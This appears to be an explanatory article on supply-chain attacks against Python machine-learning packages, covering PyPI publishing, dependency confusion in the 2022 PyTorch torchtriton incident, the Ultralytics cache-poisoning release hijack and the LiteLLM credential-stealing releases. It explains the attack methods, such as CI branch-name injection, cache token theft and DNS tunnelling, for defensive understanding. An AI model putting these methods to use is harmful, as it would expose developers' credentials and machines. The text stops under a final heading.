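# Supply-chain attacks on Python machine-learning packages

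## How Python packages are published, chosen and installed

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they trust and install on purpose. In Python, the language of most machine-learning research, that component is usually a package, which is a bundle of code that a person or company publishes for others to reuse. The attacker may also target the build system or the publishing credentials, which Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* counts as parts of the same chain.

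Installers download packages from a server called a package index. The public default is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which listed roughly 864,000 packages when Nesbitt (2026) surveyed it. Anyone can upload to it. PyPI's staff and volunteers remove malware, but its December 2024 post *Supply-chain attack analysis* leaves it to users to review software before they install it.

### Publishing a release

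A maintainer first turns the project's source code into a file with a name and a version number. This file is either a source distribution, which holds the code and instructions for building it, or a wheel, which holds files that an installer only has to copy into place. To upload either one, the maintainer must prove to PyPI that they may publish under that project's name.

The older form of proof is an API token, a long string from PyPI that works like a password for uploads. The token does not expire quickly, and PyPI warns in its guide for publishers that a thief can use it until the owner notices and revokes it.

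Some maintainers build and upload packages by hand, but many use a CI ("continuous integration") workflow, an automated job that tests, builds or publishes a project's code. Python projects nearly always run these jobs on GitHub Actions, a service of the code host GitHub. When the maintainer labels a version in the repository, GitHub starts a temporary machine that builds the wheel and sends it to PyPI. If the workflow uses an API token, the token is stored in the repository's secrets, where the job can read it. Workflows also use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. Nesbitt compares this to installing a package, except that a workflow usually refers to an action by a label that the action's owner can later move to other code. A project's releases can therefore depend on code from people who aren't named anywhere in the package.

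Trusted publishing replaces the stored token. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and which workflow may publish the project. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) sets out what then happens at each release:

1. The workflow builds the package and obtains from GitHub a signed identity token, which states the repository and the workflow.
2. It sends this identity token to PyPI.
3. PyPI checks the token against the projects that trust this workflow and returns an API token for those projects only.
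4. The workflow uploads the package with that API token, which expires 15 minutes after PyPI creates it.

By Nesbitt's count, about 22% of the roughly 56,000 repositories that use the standard publishing action had switched to this scheme by May 2026. The scheme removes the long-lived secret but makes the workflow's identity the credential, so an attacker who gets code to run inside the publishing job can obtain a valid token.

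The same identity supports attestations, which are signed records of which repository and workflow produced a package file. To make one, the workflow creates a single-use pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public key, with its identity token, to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow. The workflow signs the file with the private key, which it can then discard, and a public log records the signing.

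PyPI's *Security model and considerations* states that a valid attestation shows that a file came from the named workflow and has not been altered since. It also lets observers notice when a project's releases start coming from somewhere else. It does not show that the repository is trustworthy, or that nobody inserted malicious code before or during the build. A malicious file can therefore have a valid signature, which does not protect the people who install it. One example is LiteLLM, a gateway through which teams send requests to many AI providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that on 21 October 2026 its official release pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, which stole credentials.

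### Choosing what to install

The standard installer for Python packages is pip, developed by a volunteer group called the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA). A popular alternative is uv, from the company Astral. The user supplies a list of requirements, often in a text file, with a package name and sometimes a version limit on each line. The installer looks up each name on an index, picks a version, reads what that version itself requires, and repeats the search until the set is complete. Astral calls the packages on the user's own list direct dependencies and the packages they bring in, which the user may never have heard of, transitive dependencies.

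According to PyPA's *pip install*, pip picks the latest version of a package that satisfies the constraints. It normally leaves a package alone if a suitable version is already installed, so a new release goes first to people who ask for an upgrade and to fresh environments, such as a newly rented cloud machine or a CI job that starts from nothing.

Suppose that a project called `examplepkg` has reached version 2.0.0, and that it needs any recent version of another package, `helperpkg`. A researcher can ask for it in three ways:

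```
examplepkg
examplepkg==2.0.0
examplepkg==2.0.0 --hash=sha256:(64 hexadecimal digits)
```

The first line is unpinned, and the second pins the version. The third also includes a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. pip computes the hash of the file it downloads and compares it with the one in the list, and the two won't match if anybody has changed the file. The table shows what a fresh installation does after each of three actions by an attacker.

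| Requirement | Malicious `examplepkg` 2.0.1 appears | Malicious new `helperpkg` appears | A second index offers another file as `examplepkg` 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned | pip installs it | pip installs it | pip may install it |
| Version-pinned | pip stays with 2.0.0 | pip installs it | pip may install it |
| Hash-pinned | pip stays with 2.0.0 | pip stops with an error unless the list pins and hashes `helperpkg` too | pip rejects the file |

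People tend to overlook that a version pin covers only the package on that line. The versions of its transitive dependencies can still change unless the user pins them too. Hash-checking closes this gap. PyPA's *Secure installs* explains that a single hash in the requirements list makes hashes compulsory for every package, including dependencies, unless the user turns the rule off. The hash must come from the user's own list, because a hash supplied by the index along with the file does not protect against tampering at the index. Neither pinning nor hash-checking helps a researcher who first recorded the hash from a malicious file, because that file will match every time.

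Both installers can also ignore recent uploads, such as those less than seven days old. This rule, called a cooldown, works only if the index provides each file's upload time.

The last column of the table depends on how an installer handles multiple indexes. Users of pip can add other indexes alongside PyPI. pip searches them all without giving any priority and takes the best version it finds. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats their files as interchangeable. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv by default checks PyPI last, stops at the first index that has a package with the requested name, and considers only the versions there.

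### When package code runs

Downloading a malicious file does no harm until something executes it. Python offers three occasions.

A package's code can run as early as installation. To install a source distribution, pip must first build a wheel from it, which involves running the package's own build code. PyPA states that, by default, pip may run arbitrary code from the packages it handles. Users can tell pip to accept only wheels, which it unpacks without running the package's code, but packages that offer no wheel will then fail to install.

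A package's code can next run at import, when a program loads the package to use it. Python then executes all the top-level code in the imported module, meaning every statement outside a function, according to the Python 3.15 release notes. Malicious code in a module that no program imports does not run.

A `.pth` file in the directory where Python keeps installed packages can act as a startup hook, running code before the user's program imports anything. These files exist mainly to list extra directories in which Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import", including any other statements on that line (Warsaw, 2026, *PEP 829*). The hook runs whenever Python starts in that environment, regardless of which program the user is running.

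Attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026. In version 1.82.7, they put their code in one of the package's modules, so it ran only after an import. In 1.82.8, they added a `.pth` file, and *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) points out that installing the package was enough to trigger the code. The second release therefore also exposed people who had received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency and never used it.

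Python's developers have started to restrict this route. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduces `.start` files, which name a function for Python to call at startup, and begins a three-year phase-out of executable lines in `.pth` files. A function in an ordinary module is easier to inspect than a line of code in a configuration file. But a malicious package can still include a `.start` file, and according to the notice of the Python Steering Council's decision to accept *PEP 829*, the wider threat model is largely unchanged.

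### Where the attacks enter

The attacks in the following sections each abuse a different step of this process.

In a lookalike attack, the attacker publishes a package whose name imitates a real one or suggests a real product, then relies on somebody typing or copying the wrong name. In the most common form, typosquatting, the name is a likely misspelling of the real one. The installer works as intended and fetches exactly what the user asked for, so pinning the version or checking a hash would only lock in the wrong package. Real Python warns that AI coding agents can also get names wrong and install packages whose names they have made up.

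Dependency confusion exploits installers that search more than one package index. Suppose a laboratory keeps `helperpkg` on its own index, and an attacker uploads a package with the same name and a higher version number to PyPI. An installer that searches both indexes and prefers the higher version fetches the attacker's package, even though the user spelled the name correctly. A Python Enhancement Proposal, a design document for changes to the language and its tools, describes this as a long-standing class of attack. The best-known case in machine learning occurred in December 2022 and involved torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's test builds. PyPA's *Package Indexes*, a manual page for the installer Pipenv, gives this danger as the reason Pipenv now ties each package to one index.

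In a release hijack, the attacker publishes a malicious version under a genuine project's name, so users can install it even when they request the right package from the right index. The attacker may have stolen an API token, taken over a maintainer's account or interfered with the CI workflow. One way to interfere with the workflow is cache poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered files in a store that a later, more privileged workflow reuses. An existing version pin protects better against release hijacks than against the other two attacks, because the malicious version is nearly always a new one.

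### Why machine-learning work adds exposure

Most Python users never need an index other than PyPI, but users of PyTorch's graphics-card builds often do. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has separate builds for ordinary processors and for different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The project serves these builds from its own indexes. When someone adds one of these indexes in pip, pip searches it and PyPI without giving either priority, which is the condition that dependency confusion requires.

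uv's stricter default protects against this, but it gets in the way. Arampatzis, in *uv*, a guide to installing PyTorch, describes how. The PyTorch index also carries a few common packages, among them the numerical library NumPy, but only in older versions. When a project needs a newer NumPy, uv finds the name on the PyTorch index, looks no further and reports an error. The guide's remedy is a setting called `unsafe-best-match`, which makes uv compare versions across all indexes. Astral's manual warns that this setting exposes users to dependency confusion, and offers a safer way out: mark the PyTorch index as one from which uv may take only the packages that the user assigns to it.

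Researchers who want a feature before its official release install nightly builds, which a project compiles automatically from its latest code. pip skips such pre-release versions unless the user requests them, and its general option for requesting them, `--pre`, applies to every package in the installation. Because nightly users want the newest file from a second index, version pins and cooldowns are of little use to them.

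A framework for training or evaluating models may install libraries for data handling, cloud storage and access to model providers, each with its own dependencies. An attacker can target the maintainers, tokens and workflows of any project in this dependency tree, so a researcher who checks only the framework leaves the other projects unchecked.

An attacker also finds different things on a researcher's machine than on an ordinary office computer. Researchers rent computing power, so their machines hold cloud keys. They also hold SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for Hugging Face, the main public host for models and datasets. Depending on its permissions, a token lets its holder download restricted models or upload files in the owner's name. Code from a package normally runs with the rights of the user who started Python, so it can read whatever that user can read.

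The LiteLLM release of October 2026 searched for much of this. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, SSH keys, Git credentials and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. Cornelißen adds that on cloud machines the malware also queried the metadata service, an internal address that gives a machine temporary credentials for its own role, so it could obtain credentials even from a machine with no stored cloud key. About four and a half hours after the upload, somebody was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the accounts could reach, according to the security company Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

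## The PyTorch nightly compromise of December 2022

Triton is a programming language and compiler for neural-network code that runs on graphics cards. In late 2022, the nightly builds of PyTorch for Linux depended on it under the package name `torchtriton`. PyTorch published that package only on its own nightly index and had not claimed the name on PyPI. A stranger then registered the name on PyPI and uploaded a copy of the package containing a malicious program. According to PyTorch's 31 December notice, people who used pip to install a Linux nightly between 25 and 30 December received the malicious copy.

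The attacker did not need to break into PyTorch's repository, accounts or index. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, a post on a personal security blog, explains that the genuine file was too large for PyPI, so PyTorch hosted it elsewhere. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal for preventing such attacks, points out that PyTorch designed its index to be used together with PyPI. Users who followed the installation instructions therefore had both enabled. Pip found `torchtriton` among the nightly build's requirements, so users never typed the name themselves.

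PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. It removed the dependency from its source code at 22:49 GMT that day, according to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. PyTorch also took down the nightly packages that required the malicious package. The stable releases were not affected.

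### How pip chose between the two indexes

PyTorch said pip installed the malicious package because PyPI "takes precedence", and linked to issue 8606 in pip's bug tracker. The security company Wiz repeated this explanation in *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*. According to PyPA's manual, however, pip gives no index priority and chooses by version number. Issue 8606 is a long discussion about whether pip should let users rank their indexes, which it doesn't.

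The steps appear in pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)*, a page for developers:

1. pip collects the addresses of all the indexes in use, which are PyPI by default and any that the user has added.
2. It looks up the package name on each index and puts all the files it finds into one list.
3. It discards files that do not suit the machine, the Python version, or the user's version limits and hashes.
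4. It sorts the remaining files and takes the best one.

By the fourth step, it no longer matters which index a file came from. Stufft traces the weakness to the second step. Each index has its own set of names, so files called `torchtriton` on two indexes may come from different authors, but pip treats them as versions of one project.

PyTorch gave no version numbers in its notice. Safety's *PyPi* (2023), a database entry for the malicious package, gives the latest version as 3.0.0. Anaconda's *torchtriton*, which lists files that PyTorch offered through a different package manager, includes several genuine builds numbered 2.0.0 followed by a plus sign and a build label. If the nightly index used the same numbers, as seems likely, pip compared 3.0.0 with 2.0.0 and chose the higher. This is consistent with the blog post's report that the attacker chose a number one higher than PyTorch's.

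The table compares the "precedence" explanation with pip's actual behaviour and with uv's default, which is to search PyPI last. In this comparison, the nightly index offers version 2.0.0 with a build label, and the requirement sets no version limit.

| Version on PyPI | If PyPI took precedence | pip's choice | uv's default choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | the PyPI file | the PyPI file | PyTorch's file |
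| 2.0.0 | the PyPI file | PyTorch's file | PyTorch's file |
| 0.0.1 | the PyPI file | PyTorch's file | PyTorch's file |

In the second row, pip prefers PyTorch's file because a version with a build label ranks above the same version without one. PyPI forbids such labels, according to *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft on how installers handle several indexes. The attacker therefore needed a version number higher than PyTorch's. The third row applies to the repair, in which PyTorch later put a harmless package with a very low version number on PyPI. If PyPI really took precedence, that package would have blocked the genuine one.

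The outcome also depended on how strictly the nightly build specified `torchtriton`. If it had required one exact build, including the label, pip would have discarded the stranger's version 3.0.0 in the third step. Since pip installed it, the requirement was presumably looser.

### What the malicious program did

The attacker copied PyTorch's package and added a compiled program called `triton`. According to PyTorch, the program first collected the machine's name, the current user, the working directory, the DNS servers and all environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs inherit when they start, and researchers often store cloud keys and access tokens in them.

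It then read these files:

- the machine's table of network names and its list of user accounts
- the user's Git configuration, which normally holds a name and an email address
- everything in the folder for SSH keys
- the first 1,000 files in the home directory

The malware could send only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. That limit is high enough for a private key or a configuration file but far too low for the weights of a large model. An attacker with the right key could still download the weights later from wherever the owner stored them.

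It is less clear whether the program took cloud logins stored in files. Command-line tools often keep these in hidden folders in the home directory. PyTorch describes the search of that directory with a pattern that skips hidden files in a Linux shell, and it lists the SSH folder and the Git configuration separately.

The program sent the data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A program can encode a piece of a file as the first part of a name and ask a DNS server to look it up. Whoever controls the domain at the end of that name receives the query and can put the pieces back together. This method, called DNS tunnelling, needs no connection to a website, and many networks that restrict other traffic let DNS queries through. In this case, the program encrypted its queries and sent them to a particular DNS server instead of the machine's own.

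The program ran only when a user's code imported `triton`, not when the package was installed. PyTorch says that this required explicit code and was not PyTorch's default behaviour. When a forum user asked whether importing PyTorch alone would have run the program, the reply repeated that statement.

This protected some of the people who had installed the package, but perhaps not the keenest users of the nightlies. PyTorch was then preparing version 2.0, whose main attraction was a new compiler. The forum notice mentions TorchDynamo, a part of that compiler, as an important reason for trying the nightly build. The compiler used Triton to generate code for graphics cards, so people who tried it in a nightly build probably imported the package.

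### The uploader's explanation

The uploader claimed to be a researcher. On the package's PyPI page, they wrote that it was not the real `torchtriton`, that its purpose was "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities", and that readers could get the real package from PyTorch. Security Affairs reported that the domain that received the data displayed a similar message for people who found it in their logs.

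The uploader apologised in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, quoted in TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*, and said they had not intended to steal secrets. They said they had collected more data this time because the machine's name, the username and the working directory had often not been enough to identify the people affected in earlier investigations. They also said they had reported the problem on 29 December to Facebook, whose parent company created PyTorch. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* adds that they claimed to have sent reports to companies through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to Tech Monitor, they said they had offered to hand over the package.

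Parts of this are plausible. Researchers upload packages under unclaimed names to find out who would install them, a method that Alex Birsan made well known in 2021. A thief also has little reason to label a package as fake or to talk to the press. The Git configuration would have helped with the stated aim, since it often contains an email address.

The SSH keys are much harder to explain, because nobody needs a private key to identify a machine's owner, and copying one puts the owner at risk. The label on PyPI is also weak evidence of good faith, because it took almost no effort to write and people whose installer fetched the package automatically would never have seen it. A reply in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain* advised readers not to trust the description on PyPI. Even if the report to Facebook was genuine, it came four days after the first affected installations.

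The uploader said they had deleted the collected data, but Wiz noted that nobody had verified this and still recommended replacing any secrets stored on affected machines.

### Why the number of victims is unknown

Reports of the number of downloads differ. BleepingComputer counted more than 2,300, according to SC Media, while Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* gives 2,386 and Wiz gives over 3,000. They may have counted at different times. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites the security company Snyk for an average of just over 2,700 downloads a week. That average probably includes downloads of the malicious copy, because the genuine package was never on PyPI under that name.

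The number of downloads can differ from the number of victims. Automated tests may download a package again each time they run, and security companies download new packages to scan them, both of which inflate the count. The count can also be too low, because a team can download a package once, build it into a system image and copy that image to many machines. pip also caches downloaded files for reuse, which is why PyTorch told users to empty the cache as well as uninstall the packages.

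Some recipients never imported `triton`, so the program never ran on their machines. The uploader's collection would have been the best record of whose data was taken, but the uploader says they deleted it.

Wiz compared its count of malicious downloads with about 1.5 million downloads of the main PyTorch package in the same period, which it describes as free of the malicious code. The malicious downloads were about 0.2% of the total, but that percentage is a poor measure of the risk to nightly users. A fairer comparison would use the number of Linux nightly installations during those six days.

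### The renamed dependency and the placeholder

PyTorch renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered an empty placeholder package under that name on PyPI. The placeholder prevents anyone else from registering the name, and its version number, 0.0.1, is so low that pip chooses the genuine builds over it. PyTorch also asked PyPI to give it ownership of the old name and remove the malicious version.

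Another forum thread, *How long are nightly whls available*, shows the effect of the arrangement in October 2024. A user tried to install an older nightly build directly from its file, without telling pip to search PyTorch's index. The installation failed because the build required `pytorch-triton` 3.0.0 with a specific build label, and pip could find only version 0.0.1.

The requirement shown in the error also gives stronger protection than the placeholder. PyPI does not accept build labels, so no file there could satisfy it, whatever version number an attacker chose. PyTorch's developers used another precaution in their own work. Debian's *install_triton_wheel.sh*, a script from PyTorch 2.6, fetches the package only from PyTorch's index.

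Stable releases no longer need a separate name for Triton. Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton* reports that PyTorch 2.7.1 requires exactly version 3.3.1 of `triton`, both on PyPI and on PyTorch's own index. The Triton project already publishes on PyPI under that name, so an attacker would have to hijack the project rather than simply register the name.

According to the forum reply that advised against trusting the uploader, placeholders are common practice and Nvidia uses them for its CUDA packages. But somebody must remember to register each name before an attacker does. Stufft adds that a project may be unable to do so if the name is too generic or the index prohibits defensive registration.

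### PEP 708

Stufft wanted to protect users who don't take precautions. Under PEP 708, an index can publish whether packages with the same name belong together. The index's operator can declare that a package "tracks" a project on another index, as a mirror would. Alternatively, a project's owner can list every index where the project appears, and installers trust the list only if all those indexes agree on it.

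An installer that finds the same name on two indexes without such a link should stop with an error. If pip had followed this rule in December 2022, it would have found `torchtriton` on both indexes and refused to install either copy. Stufft acknowledges that an attacker could still register a name to block installations. Users would then have to wait for the index to remove the package, or tell their installer which index to use.

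PEP 708 was still only provisionally accepted in February 2026. Before it can become final, PyPI, at least one other index and pip must all implement it, with the feature in pip switched off at first. According to the acceptance message in the *PEP 708* discussion thread, the reason for this caution is that the proposal specifies how indexes publish the information but does not require installers to use it.

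### Ranking the indexes in uv and pip

uv first appeared after the attack, and Astral's manual cites `torchtriton` as an example of what its first-index rule prevents. The rule was still the default in August 2026. Unlike PEP 708, it does not depend on cooperation between indexes.

Sarahan calls this approach "index priority" and pip's approach "version priority". In the draft, he also warns that if the trusted index is temporarily unreachable, an installer using index priority could move on to the next index and find an attacker's package there. He recommends that installers stop with an error instead. PEP 766 was still a draft in July 2026, and it would not change any installer's default.

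pip still pools its indexes. The behaviour has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Safety's *CVE-2018-20225* records the reply that it is intended and that users are responsible for adding indexes safely. pip's manual now warns that adding an index to obtain packages missing from the main one is unsafe. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, offers packages for testing installers, confirms that the problem remains in pip, and writes that the maintainers have refused to change it. A post in *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, gives a milder account: the maintainers are not opposed, but nobody has produced a proposal that answers all the questions and manages the transition.

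In January 2026, a contributor submitted code for an option to make pip rank package indexes (Ashutosh0x, 2026, *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion (#8606)*). The maintainers had not accepted it by February. With this option, pip would start with the main index, which is PyPI by default, and stop at the first index that has a match. If a user had added PyTorch's nightly index in the usual way, pip would still have checked PyPI first and installed the stranger's `torchtriton`. To be safe, the user would have had to make PyTorch's index the main one and add PyPI after it.

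### Whether installation instructions still mix indexes

At the time of the attack, the command for installing a nightly used pip's `--extra-index-url` option, which makes pip search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI. The user who complained in October 2024 had installed a nightly with `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI with PyTorch's index, so pip cannot install a package from PyPI instead. For this to work, PyTorch's index must carry every package that PyTorch requires, which may be why it also holds packages such as NumPy.

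Many users of the stable version don't need a second index either. According to Astral's 2026 guide to installing PyTorch, the default installation on Linux takes a GPU build from PyPI. Users still need PyTorch's index for some other builds, such as the CPU-only build for Linux.

Some instructions still combine the two indexes in the unsafe way. The guide by Arampatzis, which uses uv's `unsafe-best-match` setting, was online in May 2026, although one guide does not show how common the advice is. With that setting, uv would have compared the two `torchtriton` files by version number, as pip did, and installed the malicious one.

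## The Ultralytics release hijack of December 2024

Ultralytics is a Maryland software company that develops YOLO, a family of models for finding and labelling objects in images. Unlike the PyTorch compromise, the attack on its Python package, `ultralytics`, was a release hijack. An attacker published four malicious versions on PyPI between 4 and 7 December 2024, when the package had about 60 million downloads, according to the security company ReversingLabs.

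The attacker made the project's own release workflow build a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and publish them. They uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly with an old API token.

### A privileged workflow that strangers could start

Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public repository (a fork), change the copy and ask the owners to merge the changes (a pull request). Many projects run a CI workflow on every pull request, so a stranger can start a job on the project's behalf.

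GitHub offers two triggers for such jobs. The ordinary one, `pull_request`, gives a job started from a fork no secrets and a token with limited rights, according to Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026). The other, `pull_request_target`, runs the job with the rights of the repository that receives the request. The job can then read the repository's secrets and, unless the owners restrict it, change the repository's contents, according to Legit Security's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*. Some jobs need these rights, and the trigger becomes dangerous when the job also executes something that the sender of the request controls. GitHub's documentation has warned about this since 2021, as Nesbitt notes in *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026).

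At Ultralytics, the attacker controlled the name of a branch, which is a separate line of changes within a repository. The project's `format.yml` workflow used the privileged trigger and called an action from another Ultralytics repository. One step of that action ran a short shell script to fetch the contributor's branch, and the script contained a placeholder for the branch's name.

GitHub's runner, the program that carries out a workflow, fills in such placeholders before it passes the script to the shell. The shell receives a single piece of text, in which nothing separates the contributor's characters from the maintainers'. If part of the name is a valid command, the shell executes it. Woodruff (2025) demonstrates in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* that quotation marks around the placeholder do not help, because the contributor can include a quotation mark that closes them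 early. The safe method is to store the name in an environment variable and refer to that variable in the script. The shell then reads the script before it looks up the name, and treats the name as data.

The attacker gave a branch a name that was also a command to download and run a script. Opening a pull request from that branch ran the command, without any maintainer having to approve or merge the request.

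Ultralytics had already fixed this flaw once. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported it on 14 August 2024, and the company released a corrected version of the action the same day. A later version reintroduced the flaw on 24 August, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The August advisory, which Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`* reproduces, had described the exact combination of a crafted branch name and the privileged trigger, so the flaw was public for more than three months before an attacker used it.

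Wiz's early report *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* attributes the attack to a different workflow, "Publish Docs", and quotes the ordinary trigger from its file. A pull request from a fork would have had no access to secrets under that trigger, so `format.yml`, which both Woodruff and Snyk name, fits the later events better.

### How the cache carried the attack into the release

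Someone tried out the attack on the evening of 3 December, when an account with a random-looking name submitted a pull request containing a script to steal tokens. The next evening, an account called `openimbot` opened two more pull requests. Snyk says they were opened at 19:33 and 19:57 UTC, while GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* dates the activity on the first to between 19:57 and 20:32. By either timeline, the malicious release followed within 80 minutes.

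The attacker deleted the script afterwards, but GitGuardian, which scans public commits for leaked secrets, still had a copy. The script was the demonstration code from Khan's May 2024 post *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, which introduced cache poisoning on GitHub Actions. It searched the machine's memory for the repository's cache access token and the cache server's address, and sent both to a temporary web address. Woodruff concludes that the attacker also took the other secrets available to the job, including an access token for the project's bot account and an API token for PyPI.

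The cache saves later jobs from having to download and build the same packages again. The Ultralytics release workflow used it for pip's files.

GitHub's cache system is meant to limit which branches can share cached files. A job looks for a cache entry first from its own branch, then from the repository's default branch, which normally holds the current version of the project. Entries on the default branch are therefore the most useful to an attacker. A job triggered by `pull_request_target` runs in the context of the default branch even when the pull request comes from a fork, so an attacker can use it to plant files where the release workflow will look for them.

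The cache's separation between branches was also weak. Woodruff explains that the job's machine, not GitHub's server, determines which branch a cache entry belongs to. The server checks only the cache token, which every workflow run in the repository receives. The token stays valid for six hours, so an attacker who copies it can keep writing to the cache after the job has finished and its machine has shut down.

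The attacker altered the stored pip files. The release workflow restored them and ran the attacker's code during the build, and the finished package contained the miner. It isn't fully clear why pip accepted the altered files. In *Usernames*, excors (2024), a reader of the news site LWN, suggests that pip's cache includes wheels built on the machine itself, whose integrity pip cannot verify, but warns that this is beyond their expertise.

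The attacker also had to get around a condition in the workflow file that let the release job run only when Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, had started it. The bot account, `UltralyticsAssistant`, removed that condition and then triggered the release. Woodruff presumes the attacker was operating the bot with a stolen token, and Khan reached the same conclusion at the time.

The attacker could therefore change the repository, but according to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the malicious code was in the files on PyPI and not in the public source code. A reviewer might have noticed the change to the workflow, but would not have found the miner by reading the package's source on GitHub.

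### Discovery, and a fix that contained the miner

Version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI at 20:51 UTC on 4 December. People noticed the miner mainly because it used so much computing power. At 23:46, a user of Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's machines, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining cryptocurrency, which Colab's automatic abuse detection had picked up.

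The next report came at 05:34, when somebody wrote on the project's GitHub page that the code on PyPI did not match the repository. A minute later, a user reported mining in the ComfyUI Impact Pack, an extension for an image-generation program that depends on Ultralytics. At 07:50, another user complained that the new version kept their processor at 100%. PyPI stopped offering 8.3.41 at 09:15, nine and a half hours after the Colab report.

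Wiz says the first warning came from ComfyUI users. According to Snyk's timeline, the Colab report came nearly six hours earlier, but it concerned a blocked account and may not have identified Ultralytics as the cause. Many affected users had never chosen to install Ultralytics, which made the source harder to find.

Ultralytics paused its automatic deployments while it investigated, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. At 12:46 on 5 December, Jocher started the release of 8.3.42, the intended fix. But the maintainers had not found where the malicious code entered, according to ReversingLabs. The release workflow restored the poisoned cache again and built the same miner into the new version. Anyone who upgraded from 8.3.41 during the next hour received the miner again. The maintainers published a clean version, 8.3.43, later that day.

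The table combines Snyk's times with the analysis of the code in Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

| Version | On PyPI (UTC) | Exposure window | When the malicious code ran | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 Dec 20:51 to 5 Dec 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | when a program created a YOLO model | mined on Linux and macOS |
| 8.3.42 | 5 Dec 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | when a program created a YOLO model | mined on Linux and macOS |
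| 8.3.45 | 7 Dec 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | at import | sent environment variables and a file listing to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 Dec 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | at import | mined on Linux |

The last two windows overlap, so at least one malicious version was available for about 22 hours in total. The miner was XMRig, a widely used program, which mined the hard-to-trace cryptocurrency Monero for the attacker. The first two versions downloaded the miner, started it and deleted its file from the disk while it kept running in memory.

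Woodruff writes that everyone was very lucky that the attacker did something "relatively harmless and noisy". A program that copied a few keys and then stopped would not have overloaded anyone's processor or attracted Colab's abuse detection. Someone might still have compared the package with the repository, as one user did, but it is unclear whether that user had already noticed the mining.

### The leftover token

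On 7 December, about 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 directly to PyPI, then 8.3.46 about 45 minutes later. Neither upload used the project's GitHub workflows, so repairing those workflows had not prevented them.

Ultralytics had set up trusted publishing but had never revoked the API token it used before, which PyPI describes as "potentially a hold-over". The release workflow no longer needed the token, but it was still among the repository's secrets and still worked. Khan wrote in the project's incident thread that Ultralytics should replace all its secrets, and that he was shocked it had not immediately done so (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). He also publicly warned about the two new versions at 04:00 on 7 December, but they stayed on PyPI for another six hours.

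Version 8.3.45 sent out the machine's environment variables as soon as a program imported the package, as the fake `torchtriton` had done. It contained no miner and was the newest release only briefly. Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer believe that the attacker was surveying the affected machines before releasing the miner in 8.3.46.

The attacker collected the data through a free public service, using one address for Linux machines and another for Macs. The service keeps only the first 100 requests to each address, and anyone who knows an address can read what it has received. Schulz and colleagues found both addresses in the package's code and read the requests they had received. The first data from a Linux machine had arrived at 01:42:36, less than a minute after the upload, and the Linux address reached its limit 43 seconds later.

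Each machine sent two requests, so the 100 stored at the Linux address represent about 50 imports. The requests came from only 24 internet addresses. GitHub Actions jobs sent 44 of the requests, SageMaker (Amazon's service for training and running models) sent four, and Colab machines with graphics cards sent two. Few people install a package by hand within two minutes of its release, so the sample mostly shows how quickly automated jobs pick up new versions. These jobs can hold valuable secrets, as the theft from Ultralytics' own workflow had just shown.

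The limit also restricted how much data the attacker could steal. If every machine sent both requests, the two addresses together stored data from about 100 imports, however many people installed the package later. But people other than the attacker could also read that data.

The official advisory understates this part of the attack. OSV's record describes all the malicious versions as miners that start when a program creates a YOLO model, and its severity score is based on no loss of confidential information. Anyone who relied on it would have had no reason to replace their keys. The record also lists versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although Schulz and colleagues found no malicious code in them.

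There is no reliable count of victims. Open Source Watch reports that the package had over 260,000 downloads in one 24-hour period after a new release. As with `torchtriton`, an unknown share of these came from automated jobs. The miner in the first two versions also ran only after a program created a model, although that is the package's main use.

### Whether the first two releases used a stored token

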